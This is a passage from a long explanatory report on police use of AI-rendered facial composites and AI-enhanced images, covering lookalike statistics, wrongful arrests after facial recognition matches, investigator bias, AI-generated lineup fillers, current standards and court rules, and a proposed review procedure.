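Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how well people can name the same witness's composite as a drawing and as a photorealistic rendering. The rendering may have the disadvantage of looking too exact. A composite is meant to be a likeness "good enough to be recognised", as *An overview of the latest developments in facial imaging* puts it, not a replica. A pencil drawing looks approximate, so someone whose neighbour has a slightly broader nose may still call the police. The same person might decide that a lifelike face with the wrong nose shows somebody else.

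## Whether tips, database searches and lineups catch what review missed

A police department can argue that a composite is only a lead. Detectives still have to find evidence against anyone it points to, so an inaccurate face may waste time but should not lead to a conviction. Goodyear describes its AI-rendered composites as leads. Discussing the picture of the dead man in Grosse Ile, Wayne State University professor Hengguang Li told WXYZ that police and the public should treat AI-generated evidence as leads. Errors that the witness and the artist missed matter much less if later steps in the investigation reliably expose them.

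Tips, database searches and lineups can catch errors that review missed only if they are independent of the image. A second person's opinion that a man looks like the picture isn't independent, but a fingerprint from the scene is, because an innocent man's prints won't match it however much he looks like the picture.

### Fifty people who look like the picture

Any picture of an ordinary-looking face will have innocent lookalikes, and an inaccurate picture will have about as many as an accurate one. To use invented numbers, suppose one adult in 10,000 looks enough like the published face for an acquaintance to call the police. A city of 500,000 adults then has about 50 such people, at most one of whom is the offender. If the picture is a good likeness, the offender lives in the city and the police know nothing else, each of the 50 has a 2 per cent chance of being him. If the picture has only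 a one in five chance of resembling him, that figure falls to about 0.4 per cent.

Independent evidence can quickly narrow down the 50. If one adult in 1,000 was near the scene at the time, and phone records show who they were, the expected number of innocent lookalikes among them is 49/1,000, or about 0.05. If the picture is a good likeness, the probability that a lookalike whose phone was there is the offender is 1/1.05, or about 95 per cent. If the picture had only a one in five chance of being a good likeness, the probability would still be 0.2/0.25, or about 80 per cent.

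When a caller has already reported that a man resembles the image, a detective who sees the same resemblance has no new evidence, but can easily count it twice. Before any evidence, the odds that a particular adult in the city is the offender are about 1 to 500,000. If the image is a good likeness, resembling it multiplies those odds by 10,000, which makes them 1 to 50. A detective who then looks at the man's photograph and treats the resemblance as new evidence multiplies the odds by 10,000 again, which makes them 200 to 1, a probability of 99.5 per cent.

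### What callers add

Publishing a composite can produce far more names than detectives can check. After British police issued a Photofit of the serial killer known as the Yorkshire Ripper, the suspect list grew to over 17,000 names (Vredeveldt and Tredoux, 2022, *Composite communication*). A press officer on the case later called the tips "100% rubbish".

Other composites have been more useful. *'Co evolving' a new way to catch criminals* describes two British police trials of the EvoFIT program. In Lancashire, 20 per cent of the composites led directly to a suspect. In Derbyshire, someone gave a name in 44 per cent of cases, and 19.3 per cent led to an arrest. The figures don't show how many of those people were guilty, or how many the police would have found anyway, but they are a good reason to keep publishing some composites.

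A tip's value depends on what the caller knows besides the face. A caller who says only that the picture looks like a neighbour may be responding to an error in the picture. If the caller adds that the neighbour was near the school that afternoon, the police can check a claim that did not come from the picture.

A caller can also correctly match a person to a published image when that person did not commit the crime. In 2012, German police arrested an actor who had played a jewel thief in a re-enactment on the television programme *Aktenzeichen XY … ungelöst*. A viewer had recognised him in the street and taken him for the real thief. Someone may likewise be right that a colleague looks like an AI-rendered composite even though the colleague is innocent.

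Police and border officers also receive composites, usually of people they have never met. Vredeveldt and Tredoux doubt that this works. In a 1999 experiment they describe, people trying to find a stranger's face among ten photographs made errors up to 30 per cent of the time, even while looking at a good photograph of him. With a composite, nobody knows how closely the picture resembles the suspect.

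A written description can help callers rule people out. In several experiments that Vredeveldt and Tredoux review, descriptions alone were more accurate than composites. In one, people did best with both, though an earlier one showed no such benefit. A description also helps when the composite is AI-rendered, because the image model cannot change the height or weight stated on the flyer.

Police may also credit a picture with a result that came from other evidence. In 2026, officers in Agra, India, arrested a man wanted for a 2002 robbery. They had used AI to make pictures of him with and without a beard from a 25-year-old photograph, and had circulated them through police databases. But according to a deputy commissioner in Hindustan Times' *Agra Police use AI to nab longest-absconding robbery accused*, officers traced him through a traffic fine issued to his wife and then a driving licence.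 Those records would have led to him whether or not the pictures looked like him.

### What a database search adds

In a facial recognition search, software rather than callers finds the matches, and it searches a much larger population than the city's. If one person in 10,000 resembles the search image, a database of 10 million people contains about 1,000 lookalikes, and the software ranks the closest ones first. A larger database is more likely to include the offender, but also more likely to include an innocent person who looks very much like the image.

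The similarity score doesn't help with this problem because it measures how close the candidate's face is to the search image, not to the offender. An innocent man whose face matches the image's errors may well score highly. An investigator who started with an AI-enhanced photograph can at least compare the candidate with the original, but one who started with an AI-rendered composite has only the drawing, which may contain the same mistake.

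The Florida case of Robert Dillon involved a real photograph, but it shows how a score can take the place of other evidence. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The responding officer photographed the security footage with a mobile phone, and facial recognition software matched one of these poor images to Dillon with "93 percent confidence", according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). Dillon lived about 300 miles away. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that the system had access at its peak to tens of millions of mugshots and driving licence photographs.

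Dillon's lawsuit lists several independent checks that could have cleared him. The restaurant's manager had recognised the offender as a regular customer. The offender was collecting food ordered in advance, so there may have been an account and a payment record. The investigator did search licence plate reader records, which did not show Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident. Police arrested him anyway, and prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer showed that he had been at work that day.

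### Comparing the suspect with the picture

When detectives compare a suspect with an image, what they already believe about him can affect what they see. Charman, Gregory and Carlucci (2009) tested this in *Exploring the Diagnostic Utility of Facial Composites* by having 93 people act as investigators and compare four suspects with a composite. The participants learned that two eyewitnesses had implicated one of the suspects, whom the researchers had picked at random, and they judged him to look the most like the composite.

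In a second study, 49 people acted as jurors, and those who believed more strongly that the defendant was guilty also saw a stronger resemblance between him and the composite. This result is harder to interpret, because the resemblance might be part of why they thought he was guilty. The random choice in the first study rules that explanation out.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a similar test with real surveillance images. In each of two tasks, 149 American adults compared an image of an offender with three candidates, all presumably innocent, whom a search had supposedly returned. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly assigned each candidate a short biography. The last column of the table covers only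 the participants who picked someone.

| Information about the candidate | Average similarity rating (1–7) | Share of wrong picks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Past convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Already in prison when the crime took place | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Former member of the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

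The scores changed how similar people found the faces, but not whom they picked. Their effect on the ratings was moderate (partial eta squared 0.10), accounting for about a tenth of the variation left after allowing for some people giving higher ratings than others. The biographies had only a small and uncertain effect on the ratings (0.02), but they did affect whom people picked, with the man with past convictions receiving about half of the wrong picks. Stewart and Kukucka report this effect as V = 0.38, although the usual formula for three options gives 0.27.

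It isn't clear why the two kinds of information had different effects. All the faces in the score task were White and all those in the biography task were Black, so the faces could explain the difference. The participants also weren't very attentive, as only 21 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had read. Some may have picked the man in prison because they noticed he was a criminal but not that he had an alibi.

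Professionals might do better, but training doesn't make them immune. In a 2006 study that Stewart and Kukucka cite, fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Such information usually has the most influence when the evidence is ambiguous, which is a particular concern with composites because people expect them to be somewhat inaccurate. A detective who believes the suspect is guilty can therefore blame any mismatch on the artist or the AI.

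The list of candidates also has no safeguard against guessing. A witness who guesses in a lineup will often pick a filler, and the police will know it was a mistake, but every face in a list of search results is a possible suspect. One paper that Stewart and Kukucka quote compares this to "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, 74 per cent of participants picked an innocent person in the score task and 57 per cent in the biography task, and in a real case nothing would have shown that they were wrong.

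### Why a lineup does not independently confirm the lead

In a lineup, the witness compares each face with the offender they remember. A lineup is therefore another memory check and less independent than it seems, even though the witness doesn't have to look at the composite. Like the earlier memory check, it catches some errors and misses others.

If the AI model added the error, the witness may reject an innocent man who matches the published face. But if the witness misremembered the offender from the start, or seeing the picture changed the memory, the man will match the memory too, and the witness will probably pick him.

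Even if the witness remembers the face well, they are more likely to pick the suspect than a filler. The composite probably got something right, such as the jaw or the eyes, and the suspect shares those features because the police used the composite to find him. The fillers may match only a general description, such as a man in his fifties with a moustache. Dillon's lawsuit makes this argument about the lineup in which a witness picked him. As Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error* explains it, software chooses a candidate because he resembles the offender, so he is likely to look more like the offender than the fillers do, and the witness picks him as the closest match.

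An experiment on choosing lineup fillers gives this some support. *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* reports that people picked the innocent suspect more often than chance would predict when the fillers looked least like him.

The example of the 50 lookalikes shows how much this matters. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that witnesses at a fair lineup pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time and an innocent one 8 per cent of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by 60/8 = 7.5, which raises the probability from 2 to about 13 per cent. If witnesses pick the innocent suspect 40 per cent of the time because of his resemblance, a pick multiplies the odds by only 60/40 = 1.5, and the probability rises to about 3 per cent. A jury would hear the same testimony in both cases, that the witness picked the defendant out of a lineup.

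Vredeveldt and Tredoux explain that Kirk Bloodsworth became a suspect in the murder of a young girl because he looked like a traditional composite that police had published. He couldn't give an adequate alibi, and witnesses identified him in a lineup, which made the case against him look stronger. A court sentenced him to death, and he later received two life terms instead. After he had spent nine years in prison, DNA analysis, which did not depend on his appearance, proved his innocence.

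### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches

More recent wrongful arrests show how investigators handle a wrong lead. The American Civil Liberties Union's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, lists 14 people whom US police arrested after incorrect facial recognition results. By June 2026, Common Dreams put the number at 15 or more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine as of March 2026. Calculating an error rate from any of these counts would also require the number of arrests that began with a search. The counts probably also leave out people who could not prove their innocence as easily as a man who was at work 300 miles away.

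No published account attributes any of these arrests to an AI-rendered composite. In the accounts that describe the search image, it came from a camera. So the cases show what can happen after an innocent person becomes a suspect, but not how often a generated face would make someone a suspect.

In at least seven of the 14 cases, according to Yu and Wessler, police followed the search with a photo lineup, and the witness picked the person the software had found. In others, the only confirmation was an officer's own comparison of two photographs. Police overlooked some large differences between suspects and the people they arrested. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

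A single search result can also look like several pieces of evidence. Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to a mailing list, and someone on it ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from facial recognition software. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, who was a suspect in the first county's case. They could have taken this for separate confirmation, although all three cases rested on the same search.

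Calling a face recognition match a lead did not prevent these mistakes. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail over thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. Her lawsuit, described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, alleges that the state and the city of West Fargo, whose police had the software, both prohibited officers from relying on a match alone. In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio's complaint alleges that the Florence police, who arrested him for check fraud in 2024, had the same rule. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his case against the detective go ahead in November 2026. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI match. The court has not yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

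Detroit adopted a stricter rule to settle another wrongful arrest case. Its officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. This addresses the problem of independence directly, because the lineup can't count as the missing corroboration.

### AI-generated fillers

Generative AI could also make lineups fairer. Police often struggle to find fillers who match a witness's description, especially if the suspect has a scar or a tattoo, and a model can produce as many faces as they need. Generated fillers also spare real people from appearing in lineups, which some German states restrict. But the suspect could stand out as the only real person among five generated ones.

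Bell, Menne and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces*. They showed 766 people a video of four football fans attacking a rival fan, followed by four lineups of six faces. Two lineups included one of the attackers, and the other two included an innocent suspect. The fillers were either real photographs or faces that Adobe Photoshop had generated from a short description. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts.

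| Lineup | Attacker present: picked him | Attacker absent: picked innocent suspect | Attacker absent: picked a filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, generated fillers | 30.3% | 5.5% | 42.3% |
| All at once, real fillers | 34.5% | 9.8% | 35.1% |
| One at a time, generated fillers | 34.5% | 10.1% | 61.1% |
| One at a time, real fillers | 34.3% | 13.7% | 51.0% |

With generated fillers, people picked the innocent suspect less often, and Bell and colleagues found no significant loss in their ability to detect the attacker. To measure fairness, they used a model in which a witness may pick a suspect from memory, because he stands out, or by guessing. The probability of picking an innocent suspect from six faces is:

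P(innocent suspect) = (1 − d) × [b + (1 − b) × g/6]

Here d is the chance that the witness realises the offender is absent, b is the chance of picking the suspect because he stands out, and g is the chance of guessing. In a perfectly fair lineup, b is zero. Bell and colleagues found b indistinguishable from zero with generated fillers and slightly above zero with real ones, and they call the lineups with generated fillers perfectly fair.

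That may be a little too generous. In a fair lineup of six, an innocent suspect should receive one in six of the picks, or 16.7 per cent. With generated fillers, he received 59 of 454, or 13 per cent. The model can't represent a suspect being picked less often than his fair share, because b can't fall below zero. The shortfall could be partly chance, or the generated faces may have attracted picks for some other reason. In the memory task by Sulimani and colleagues, people also tended to choose generated faces they had never seen over real faces they had seen. If witnesses do this in lineups, generated fillers would protect innocent suspects but could also draw picks away from guilty ones.

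The conditions also favoured the generated faces. The researchers discarded images with obvious flaws, put every face on a black background, matched the colours and showed the pictures at only 142 × 214 pixels, which would hide much of the skin texture. All the faces were of White men. Michigan Technology Law Review's *Expanding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Photographic Eyewitness Lineups* describes an experiment by Greenspan and Bergold, also limited to White men, in which people largely failed to tell real faces from generated ones in lineups. It warns that if the generator does badly in a particular case, the suspect would stand out among five obvious fakes.

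In September 2026, East Texas A&M University announced a $100,000 project to study these risks. According to the university's *Can AI Make Police Lineups Fairer?*, the psychologist Curt Carlson and colleagues will run online experiments with thousands of people and use eye-tracking glasses to see whether witnesses look at real and generated faces differently. Carlson is concerned that a real suspect may stand out from generated fillers, and that the fillers may look so much like a guilty suspect that the witness can't pick him out.

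None of the published experiments used a suspect whom police had found through a composite. Generated fillers might be particularly useful in such cases, because police could make five faces that look as much like the composite as the suspect does. An innocent man chosen for his resemblance to the composite would then be at much less of a disadvantage, and a witness who remembered the composite instead of the offender would have no particular reason to pick him. But if the composite was a good likeness, the fillers would also look like the offender, and the witness would find it harder to identify the offender in the lineup.

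## What standards and police policies now require

Tips, searches and lineups often fail to expose a wrong face, so much depends on the instructions police give the people who check the image beforehand. A short OSAC document from January 2026 is one of the most specific sets of instructions in force, but it covers only facial recognition searches.

### OSAC's rule for face searches

OSAC wrote the document, which is on NIST's website, for people who run face searches or examine the results. Investigators may search with a photograph enhanced by generative AI, using "extreme caution", because the search might return the right person. But whoever decides whether a candidate is a possible match must compare the candidate with the original, unedited image, not the AI output. Earlier standards already instructed examiners to base their final opinion on the original. The new document extends this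 to the first decision about whether a candidate is worth pursuing.

OSAC reasons that a better-looking image is not necessarily more useful for identifying someone, so the rule applies even when the output looks good. Such an image's forensic value "may be diminished", and a search with it may return innocent people with high scores. OSAC knew of no research on generative tools in investigators' face searches. Das and colleagues and Ugail and colleagues have measured how enhancement changes a search's accuracy, but neither team studied investigators using the results. The rule is therefore based on an understanding of how generators work and a few examples, not on measured error rates.

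The rule helps most when the original image still shows useful detail. If a generator has narrowed the offender's nose, an investigator who checks the original may see, even through the blur, that a narrow-nosed candidate doesn't fit.

If the original image is too poor to show the nose, the comparison can't clear an innocent man, because his face may be one of many that fit the blur. The comparison should then be treated as inconclusive, and OSAC's rule at least stops investigators from using invented detail to decide.

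OSAC does not tell departments to keep the AI output away from the person making the comparison. Someone who has just studied a sharp version of the face may see its features in the blurry original. Howard and colleagues found that a label reading "same person" made volunteers more willing to accept a match, and a lifelike AI-generated face might well have a similar effect.

An AI-rendered composite has no original in OSAC's sense, because the drawing it is based on records a witness's memory of the offender, not the offender himself. A department could adapt the rule by comparing every candidate with the drawing instead of the rendering. This would cost nothing and keep the model's additions out of the comparison, but it would not correct the witness's mistakes.

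### How police departments have responded

Several departments reconsidered their use of AI only after the public objected to a picture. In League City, Texas, in early 2026, people questioned a booking photograph that an officer had made clearer with AI. Police1 reports that the department had no formal policy on AI and promised to review its practices and make sure that staff take clear booking photographs. Taking clear photographs may help more than the review, because nobody had checked this one before it went into the system, and retaking it would have made the AI unnecessary.

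Martin County, North Carolina, went further in September 2026. Investigators there had used AI to clarify a blurry image while looking for people connected to a break-in at a speedway. Sheriff Drew Robinson withdrew the picture, took responsibility for it and restricted the office to unaltered images for identifying suspects, according to Public Radio East. The rule is easy to enforce because a supervisor only has to compare the published picture with the camera file. Taken literally, it would also stop an officer from brightening a dark frame, which adds no new detail.

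Andy Rohrich, the sheriff of Chaffee County, Colorado, used an AI picture of a missing hunter to show searchers the man's clothing and equipment, but he told Denver7 that he would not use AI in criminal investigations or on images of evidence. The distinction makes sense because police can check whether a picture looks like a missing man, but not whether it looks like an unknown offender. However, the limit is narrower than it sounds, since his office already uses AI to write police reports from body camera recordings.

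The police in Leesburg, Virginia, who had cropped the face out of their ChatGPT image, also told Kaplan they would not use it as evidence.

In September 2026, New Zealand police posted a picture of a stolen guitar to which AI had added a false logo for Squier, a guitar brand. Police policy already required staff to label such images, but this did not prevent the mistake, which members of the public noticed, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook*. In Saline County, Arkansas, the sheriff's office used AI to tidy the background of a photograph of seized drugs, but the software also visibly changed the evidence on the table, Putman reports in *Ark. sheriff's office acknowledges AI edits to drug bust social media photo*. Commenters had spotted signs of AI in the picture.

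The public could catch these errors because many people know what a guitar logo or a pile of banknotes should look like. They probably wouldn't have noticed a slightly wrong nose on an unknown man.

Staff may also ignore a policy when the tool it restricts is useful enough. In *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology*, Pennington (2026) describes official documents reporting that New Zealand officers broke their own safeguards on generative AI several times during investigations in 2024 and 2025. Those cases included using AI to translate phone and online messages, which made the work much faster. Officers in a department that bans AI-enhanced photographs may be similarly tempted to break the rule when a case stalls and the only image is blurry.

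### Human oversight in European and British rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as software that searches for a face from security footage, at least two competent people must also separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police from this two-person requirement where they consider it disproportionate.

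These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The group includes some policing uses but not all, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A chatbot that turns a drawing into a face may well fall outside it, because making a picture does not obviously fit the Act's list of policing uses, which includes judging the reliability of evidence.

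Knowing about automation bias is a modest safeguard. Carragher and Hancock's volunteers left some of a face-matching system's errors uncorrected even though they had been told to correct them. The requirement for two separate confirmations is more promising, provided the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

In Britain, the National Police Chiefs' Council's 2023 covenant on AI commits forces to general principles such as transparency and accountability. Code D, the statutory code on identification in England and Wales, has a more concrete rule. Once a suspect is known and available for an identification procedure, officers must not show the witness a composite made by an artist or a computer. This prevents composites from influencing some witnesses late in an investigation, but it doesn't protect those who saw the composite earlier, who always include the witness who helped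 make it.

### What American courts require

The United States has no consistent national framework for police use of AI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. California and Utah require disclosure when police use generative AI to write reports. More than a dozen states regulate related technologies, including facial recognition.

Courts have mostly had to decide what a jury may see. In State of Washington v. Puloka, a triple-murder case, the defence wanted to show an AI-enhanced version of a ten-second phone video. Resch explains in *When AI Invents the Pixels* that the software had increased the number of pixels about 16-fold, so roughly 15 of every 16 pixels did not come from the camera. In March 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced version. The jury saw only the original and convicted Joshua Puloka that May.

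The ruling is relevant to the choice of reviewer because skill at making a picture look good did not qualify the defence's expert to vouch for its accuracy. The expert was a videographer and filmmaker with no forensic training, who didn't know what videos the model had been trained on. The judge held that the relevant opinion was that of forensic video analysts. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, those analysts had not reviewed the software, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The ruling doesn't bind other courts because it came from a trial court, but no appeal court had reversed it by December 2025. Resch also found no published US decision that allowed such video as trial evidence.

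A proposed federal rule of evidence, Rule 707, would set a standard for AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes one concern behind the rule, which is facial recognition evidence from someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Under the revised draft of May 2026, the party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps and whether someone else could reproduce the output.

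Goodyear's method would do badly on those criteria, because nobody has published a validation of it and ChatGPT can produce a different face each time from the same drawing. But the draft rule might not cover the method. It defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", which describes face-search software better than software that generates portraits. And if police use a composite only as a lead, the prosecution may never offer it at trial, in which case no judge would examine how police made it.

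The rule may never take effect. Critics argued that it could cover routine evidence such as surveillance footage and that poorer parties could not afford the experts, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In June 2026 the committee overseeing the process sent it back for more study. At expert panels in October, speakers struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from the ordinary use of software, Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports. By November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that even if they revive it, the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

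### Banning, labelling or reviewing generated faces

A ban is easiest to justify for enhanced photographs that police want to publish. Velan and colleagues found that people recognised celebrities no more often from AI enlargements than from blurred ones, so a department that publishes the original probably loses little. A ban on enhancement for face searches is harder to justify because Das and colleagues found mixed effects from ready-made models, and OSAC's rule partly protects against the extra false leads.

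Banning AI rendering of composites would still leave the drawings and any mistakes in them. In the earlier invented example, publishing the drawings instead would remove at most 20 of the 80 wrong images, and it would lose any extra attention that a lifelike face attracts. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without a direct comparison of drawings and renderings, so a permanent ban on rendering seems premature. But it is reasonable for a department to refuse to publish renderings until someone has made that comparison.

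Labels are easy to add, and every published AI image should have one so that people know they are not looking at a photograph. In the EU, companies that provide image generators must now mark the output as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for older ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). But a label does not show whether the picture is accurate, and the labels in the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues did not prevent false memories.

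An AI label doesn't necessarily satisfy the public. In June 2026, Vancouver's police posted a picture of seized drugs and cash labelled "made with AI", then replaced it after a backlash from some commenters (Steacy, 2026, *Vancouver police explain 'made with AI' image of seized drugs, cash*).

A requirement for human review is vague unless it specifies what the reviewer must do. Detectives in Spokane, Washington, made an AI image of an undercover officer holding an injured dachshund as a joke. A supervisor took it for a real photograph, although the officer's sidearm looked like a pirate's flintlock pistol, and passed it to a communications official. A cropped version reached the local newspaper. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated images fool Spokane city officials twice in six days* reports that several people missed the signs, each trusting the person who had handled the image before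 them.

Adding reviewers helps only if they judge independently. Suppose each of three reviewers would catch half of the wrong images. If their misses are unrelated, 12.5 per cent of the wrong images (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) will get past all three. If the second and third reviewers trust the first, 50 per cent will get past, and the file will show three approvals for each.

OSAC's rule is better than a general requirement for human review because it specifies which image to use for the comparison. A general requirement would change nothing in Goodyear, where an artist and a witness already look at every picture before the police department releases it.

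## A review procedure that fits the evidence

A better rule for AI-rendered composites would specify what each reviewer compares the image with and what the reviewer must not see beforehand. Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure like this, so its steps have to come from research on older composites and other forensic work. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

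### Controlling what people see, and when

Forensic laboratories can limit bias with linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the evidence from the crime and records what it shows before seeing any material from the suspect. For example, a handwriting expert should examine a disputed letter before seeing the suspect's handwriting, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains. An expert who sees the suspect's handwriting first may go looking for its features in the letter.

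FBI examiners did not work this way when they wrongly decided, with "100%" certainty, that a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, explain that a computer search had picked out his print. The examiners then compared it with the print from the scene without first studying each one alone, and the colleagues who verified the match already knew the first examiner's conclusion.

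*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to any kind of forensic decision. Before the work starts, the examiner or a case manager considers how strongly each piece of information could push someone towards a conclusion, how open it is to interpretation and how much the task requires it. The examiner begins with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information, and never receives anything irrelevant. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned this into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5. They rate another examiner's decision about the same evidence 4 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance.

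Many experiments have found that irrelevant information biases forensic experts, but it is less certain that changing the order of information prevents this. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, describe an experiment in which 308 lay people judged how likely the offender in an invented case was to reoffend. Irrelevant details biased their judgements equally whether they saw the details before or after using a standard scoring tool. Supporters of sequential unmasking objected that people should never see irrelevant information. It is easy to keep such information from a second artist, who doesn't need to know anything about a suspect.

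It is harder to arrange for the witness, because a memory check is impossible without showing the image. The department can only make sure that the witness's memory is on record first. The image may still influence the witness, but it can't change a description that is already in the file. For an AI-rendered composite, the order could be:

1. The witness writes a description within a few hours, says how sure they are of each feature, and later draws the face just before the interview.
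2. The artist interviews the witness and draws the face, and the department locks the drawing and notes.
3. The artist has the model render a few faces that follow the drawing and differ only where the witness was unsure.
4. A second artist, who knows nothing about any suspect, compares these faces with the drawing.
5. The witness judges the faces, and the artist makes any changes the witness asks for.
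6. The second artist checks that the final version contains those changes and no others.
7. Someone other than the first artist decides whether to release the rendering, the drawing or neither.
8. Only then does anyone run a facial recognition search or compare the image with a suspect.

### Recording the memory before showing an image

The early written description has the best support of the witness's tasks, since it nearly doubled the naming rate in the experiment by Portch and colleagues. Asking how sure the witness is of each feature has much less support, because nobody seems to have tested whether witnesses know which parts of a face they remember well. But the question takes only a few minutes, and the answers give the artist a reason to vary the features the witness is less sure of and leave the others alone.

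Drawing the face may help the witness remember it. In *Witness Artistic Rendition and its Impacts on Visual Memory*, Davidson, Houlton and Frowd (2026) had 22 people study a photograph of an American celebrity they did not recognise. Three or four hours later, half of them spent about five minutes drawing the face. All 22 then described it in a standard interview and worked with a forensic artist who had not seen the photograph.

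The people who had drawn the face recalled an average of 24.3 details, compared with 20.3 for those who had not. The difference was largest for the nose. Forty Americans then tried to name the celebrities from the artist's composites. They were right in 26 of 191 attempts (14 per cent) when the witness had drawn the face first and in 11 of 191 (6 per cent) when the witness had not. The number of wrong names was similar, at 59 and 61.

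Drawing the face first multiplied the odds of a correct name by an estimated 2.5, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 6.1, so the effect could be much smaller or larger. The artist was also the lead researcher and presumably knew which witnesses had drawn the face, which could have affected the interviews. Davidson and colleagues counted the recalled details but did not check them against the photographs, and the witnesses who recalled more did not reliably produce composites that people could name. The study did not involve AI. Still, drawing takes only five minutes and a pencil, so a department could reasonably adopt the step now.

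The researchers set aside the witnesses' own drawings, so their value for later checking is unknown. A witness's drawing might show that the eyebrows were thick and close to the eyes, but most people draw badly, so nobody should treat it as a likeness or put it into an image generator.

The department should then keep the description, the witness's drawing, the artist's drawing and the interview notes unaltered. *Four heads are better than one* (Bruce, Ness and colleagues, 2002) describes the strict rules British police once had about this. The composite went into a signed, sealed and dated envelope, with a warning that to "alter, add, tint, colour or change any details" would be tampering with evidence. An AI rendering makes nearly all of those changes, so it has to be saved as a separate file.

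### Rendering several faces instead of one

A witness who sees only one finished face may ask for changes that are too small. If the witness is sure of everything in the drawing except the jaw and the hairline, the artist could render four otherwise identical faces that combine two jaws with two hairlines. The witness can then choose between jaws instead of adjusting a single one. The evidence for this approach is indirect and comes mainly from research on anchoring.

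Running the same prompt four times is not enough, because the faces may differ in features the witness was sure of and may all contain the same guess. In the earlier invented example, nine in ten of the generated men have free-hanging earlobes. All four faces will have them about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and a reviewer could mistake the agreement for evidence.

Tests by Cooper and Farid show that consistency among AI-generated faces can be a poor sign of accuracy. They had AI models repeatedly remove a mask from a senator's photograph. Gemini's faces varied slightly less than ChatGPT's but resembled the senator less, with an average similarity score of 0.28, compared with 0.42 for ChatGPT. The artist therefore has to choose which parts of the image vary, ideally with a tool that regenerates only a marked region.

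Whether more pictures expose the witness to more suggestion seems to depend on what the pictures have in common. In the earlier example, each look moves a remembered nose a tenth of the way towards the one in the picture. A witness who remembers a width of 42 millimetres would then remember 41.4 after seeing one face with a 36-millimetre nose, and 39.9 after seeing four such faces. If the four noses measure 36, 40, 44 and 48 millimetres, the remembered width ends up at about 42.2, because the first two pictures lower it and the last two raise it.

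Real memories are unlikely to be as tidy as the one in this example, and no experiment seems to have compared showing witnesses one generated face with showing them four. But the example supports varying the uncertain features widely, stopping at about four faces and showing them in a single sitting. It also supports putting the second artist's check first, so that the artist can find errors shared by all the faces before the witness sees any of them.

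### A second artist who knows no suspect

The second artist receives the drawing, the description, the interview notes and the renderings. For each feature, they record whether the rendering matches the drawing, differs from it or shows something the drawing leaves out. If the model has narrowed the nose, the first artist corrects the rendering before showing it to the witness. If the drawing has no ears, the second artist can't say whether the rendered ears are right, but they can record that the model added them.

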